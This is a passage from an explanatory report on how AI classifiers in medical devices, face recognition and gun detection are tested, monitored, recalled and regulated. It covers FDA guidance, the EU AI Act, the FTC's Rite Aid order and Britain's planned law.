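But the plan covers only changes to the software. The earlier trouble in Aberdeen began when someone upgraded the X-ray machines without changing the classifier, so somebody would still have had to notice that the classifier needed a new threshold. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, the new version would have passed a test of average accuracy, even though 11 cancers no longer received the top score. A better plan would also require the company to examine the cancers that the old version caught and the new one misses.

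### Monitoring after release

The FDA has said less about how companies should monitor their products. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime, in which it encouraged companies to plan how they will monitor performance in use. FDA guidance is generally not binding. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance and detect changes in it.

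Manufacturers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This works well when a device visibly breaks, but nobody has an obvious reason to file a report when a classifier scores tumours too low on one make of machine, as happened in St. Gallen.

### Sixty recalled devices

Recalls provide some evidence of how often problems are discovered. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

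The study distinguishes several ways of counting recalls because one fault can lead to several recall numbers and affect several devices, so the 182 events may not represent 182 separate faults. A recall also doesn't always remove a product from use, since the manufacturer may be able to correct it with a software update. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

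The 43% figure may also overstate how typical early recalls are, because a device authorized in early 2024 couldn't yet have had a recall in its third year. The researchers also plotted how long devices went without a recall, a method that can account for their different lengths of time on the market.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This might be because testing on patients catches faults before release, but the untested devices may also have differed in other ways, such as their purpose or how widely hospitals used them. In a sample of 903 devices, Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that those with missing information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, although some of these devices may have been studied.

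Problems with incorrect use multiplied the rate of recall by an estimated 3.33. The 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a more than tenfold increase.

Neither study can give an error rate for classifiers. A low recall count might mean that a product works well or that nobody has checked it, and a company that monitors its product carefully may find more reasons to recall it.

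### Reports about a surgical device

Reports of adverse events are even harder to interpret. Acclarent had sold its TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons navigate during sinus operations, for about three years before adding a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Over those three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These figures come from *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 Reuters article republished by Tuoi Tre News.

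If the later reports cover about four years, the annual number rose roughly ninefold, from under three to about 25. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the algorithm caused the increase. Surgeons may have used the device much more often, and publicity can make people more likely to report problems. The totals also don't separate faults in the algorithm from broken cables or surgeons' mistakes.

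To estimate the algorithm's effect, one would need to know how many operations were done before and after the change, and to examine each incident. Even if a ninefold increase in incidents per operation were confirmed, it would not show that the algorithm was the cause, because Acclarent may have changed something else at the same time.

### Europe's limits on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act restricts some uses of face recognition, however accurate the software is. It generally forbids police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. The exceptions are searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and searching for suspects in certain serious crimes.

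Even then, police need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority, normally in advance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. They must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. In an emergency, some of these steps can come later.

In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives an example of a prohibited use in which police install mobile cameras in a shopping mall and use face recognition to look for wanted people. This is close to what the Metropolitan Police does in London, but Britain is outside the EU.

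Searching for fewer people also reduces false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's results for NeoFace imply about one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, checking 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people would produce about 17 false matches on average, compared with fewer than 0.02 for a watchlist of ten.

The ban covers only live identification, so it wouldn't have prevented a search like the one that led to Robert Williams's arrest. It doesn't cover gun detectors either, since they don't identify anyone. The issue didn't arise in France's Olympic experiment because the law governing it banned biometric techniques.

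### Two people for each match

The AI Act requires that a match from remote biometric identification be "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that these people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, which include some of the uses where a false match does the most damage.

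A second check helps more when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two reviewers each wrongly accepted a look-alike 30% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept him only 9% of the time. But a face that looks like the culprit's to one person will probably look like it to another, as Williams's apparently did to both the examiner and her supervisor. A second reviewer would contribute more by checking where the matched man was at the time of the crime.

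The same article requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the results, interrupt the system and remain aware of automation bias. A stop button would help with software that keeps producing false alerts, but it wouldn't have helped at Kenwood High School, where the police responded to an alert that staff had already cancelled.

### Later dates for most of the duties

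Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these duties. The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk biometric systems, including the two-person check | From 2 December 2027 |
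| Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This leaves a gap, because an unchanged classifier can become less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners. The rule might also discourage companies from improving old products.

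The Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans, so the details are still unsettled.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

The United States has no comparable federal law on face recognition, but its consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against unfair business practices. In a complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches. It said staff acting on these matches had followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

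Rite Aid's rules for watchlist photographs required, among other things, even lighting and a face turned towards the camera, but the company regularly ignored them. Many photographs came from its own security cameras, which often produced blurred images. Rite Aid also told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

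Staff in the Bronx added one photograph in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops. A poor photograph can resemble many different people, so a few such photographs can cause a large share of the false alarms.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, during its pilot or afterwards. In its contract, the first supplier disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. When a later version let staff record whether a match was correct, they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts. They recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the alerts for the Bronx photograph, and all of those were bad matches.

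Not all of these were high-confidence errors. The software gave each match a score, but the alerts generally didn't show it. Low scores were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and low-scoring matches were more likely to be false. A higher threshold would therefore have prevented some of the false alerts, but the software might also have missed some people who were on the list.

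Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A federal judge entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *Decision*. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years and requires it to delete the photographs, along with any models it derived from them. If Rite Aid uses face recognition after the ban, or another biometric surveillance system at any time, it must:

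- test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions like those in its shops, and measure differences in error rates between groups of people;
- enforce written standards for image quality;
- record whether each result was wrong and what staff did about it;
- review the watchlist every month and remove any image linked to two or more errors;
- stop using the system if it lacks reliable evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, or if it can't promptly eliminate a risk of substantial harm.

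The watchlist rule depends on record-keeping. If staff had continued to record fewer than 3% of outcomes, establishing two errors for the Bronx photograph would have taken at least about 70 alerts on average, whereas two alerts would have been enough with complete records.

The last requirement is also useful because it concerns the accuracy of the results, which can be poor even if the software correctly ignores nearly every shopper. The order binds only Rite Aid, but other companies can learn from it what the FTC considers unreasonable.

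### Britain's planned law

Britain had no Act of Parliament specifically about police face recognition when the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. Police forces relied on general policing powers, subject to data protection, human rights and equality law. The Home Office asked when police should be allowed to use the technology and who should authorize it, and proposed a single regulator for police use of face recognition and similar tools.

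The consultation ran until February 2026. Ministers still had to settle the details and put a bill to Parliament before the law could change.

Police had lobbied to keep a biased search tool for custody photographs. A law requiring that a regulator receive test results for each group of people, at the threshold police use, would have exposed the bias earlier. The regulator would also need the power to suspend the tool.

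### How the sectors compare

| | Evidence before use | Failures to report | Public error rates | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software, US | FDA review, often without a new trial | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Company tests and published studies | Manufacturer, hospital or FDA |
| Police face recognition, EU | Formal checks from December 2027 | Serious incidents, once the high-risk duties apply | No general duty to publish | Police or national authorities |
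| Police face recognition, Britain | No licence needed, though some tools had independent tests | No specific duty for false matches | Some forces publish false alerts | Police, data protection regulator or a court |
| Face recognition in shops, US | No federal approval | No general federal duty | Rare, mostly from investigations | Shop, FTC or a court |
| Gun detection in schools, US | No federal approval | No general federal duty | Rare, mostly from investigations | School district or a court |

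Strict rules before release don't guarantee good public information afterwards. The Metropolitan Police publishes how many faces it scans and how many false alerts result, but few hospitals publish running error rates for their software. The false-alert count doesn't measure how many suspects the system misses, and none of these sectors routinely publishes a reliable count of misses.

Rules on police use of face recognition in the United States vary by state and city, so they don't fit in one row. In Detroit, the limits come from the settlement with Williams, which a federal court can enforce.

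### Do the rules delay useful tools?

Delaying software that works can harm patients. In the MASAI trial, screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it. If that result held in a programme that screened a million women a year, a one-year delay would mean about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening. Doctors would find many of them later, and some might never cause harm, but earlier treatment would probably help some of the women.

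Device manufacturers object mainly to duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company developing software to detect cancer in tissue samples. European medical law already requires the company to show that the product works and to monitor it after release. The trade group argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat this work without "adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

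EU lawmakers partly accepted the complaint. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the compliance burden heavier than expected. Medical devices remain subject to both sets of rules, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, but the Commission can remove AI duties where medical law already gives at least equal protection.

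Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that people won't use medical AI unless they trust it, and that this trust depends on the AI being safe and reliable. A tool that reaches hospitals quickly may also do little good if it needs a different threshold on their machines. In St. Gallen, removing a duplicate form wouldn't have harmed anyone, but removing a test on the Philips machine could have harmed people if the programme had relied on the software.

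Regulators can require evidence without holding back every product until a long trial ends. Tinglong Dai, an author of the recall study, said in a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should either require proper human studies first or grant approvals that expire unless evidence shows the product works. With an expiring approval, hospitals could start sooner, but they would use the software on some patients before anyone knew how well it worked. For breast screening, a silent trial on each model of machine would reduce that risk, because the software could make mistakes without affecting anyone's care.
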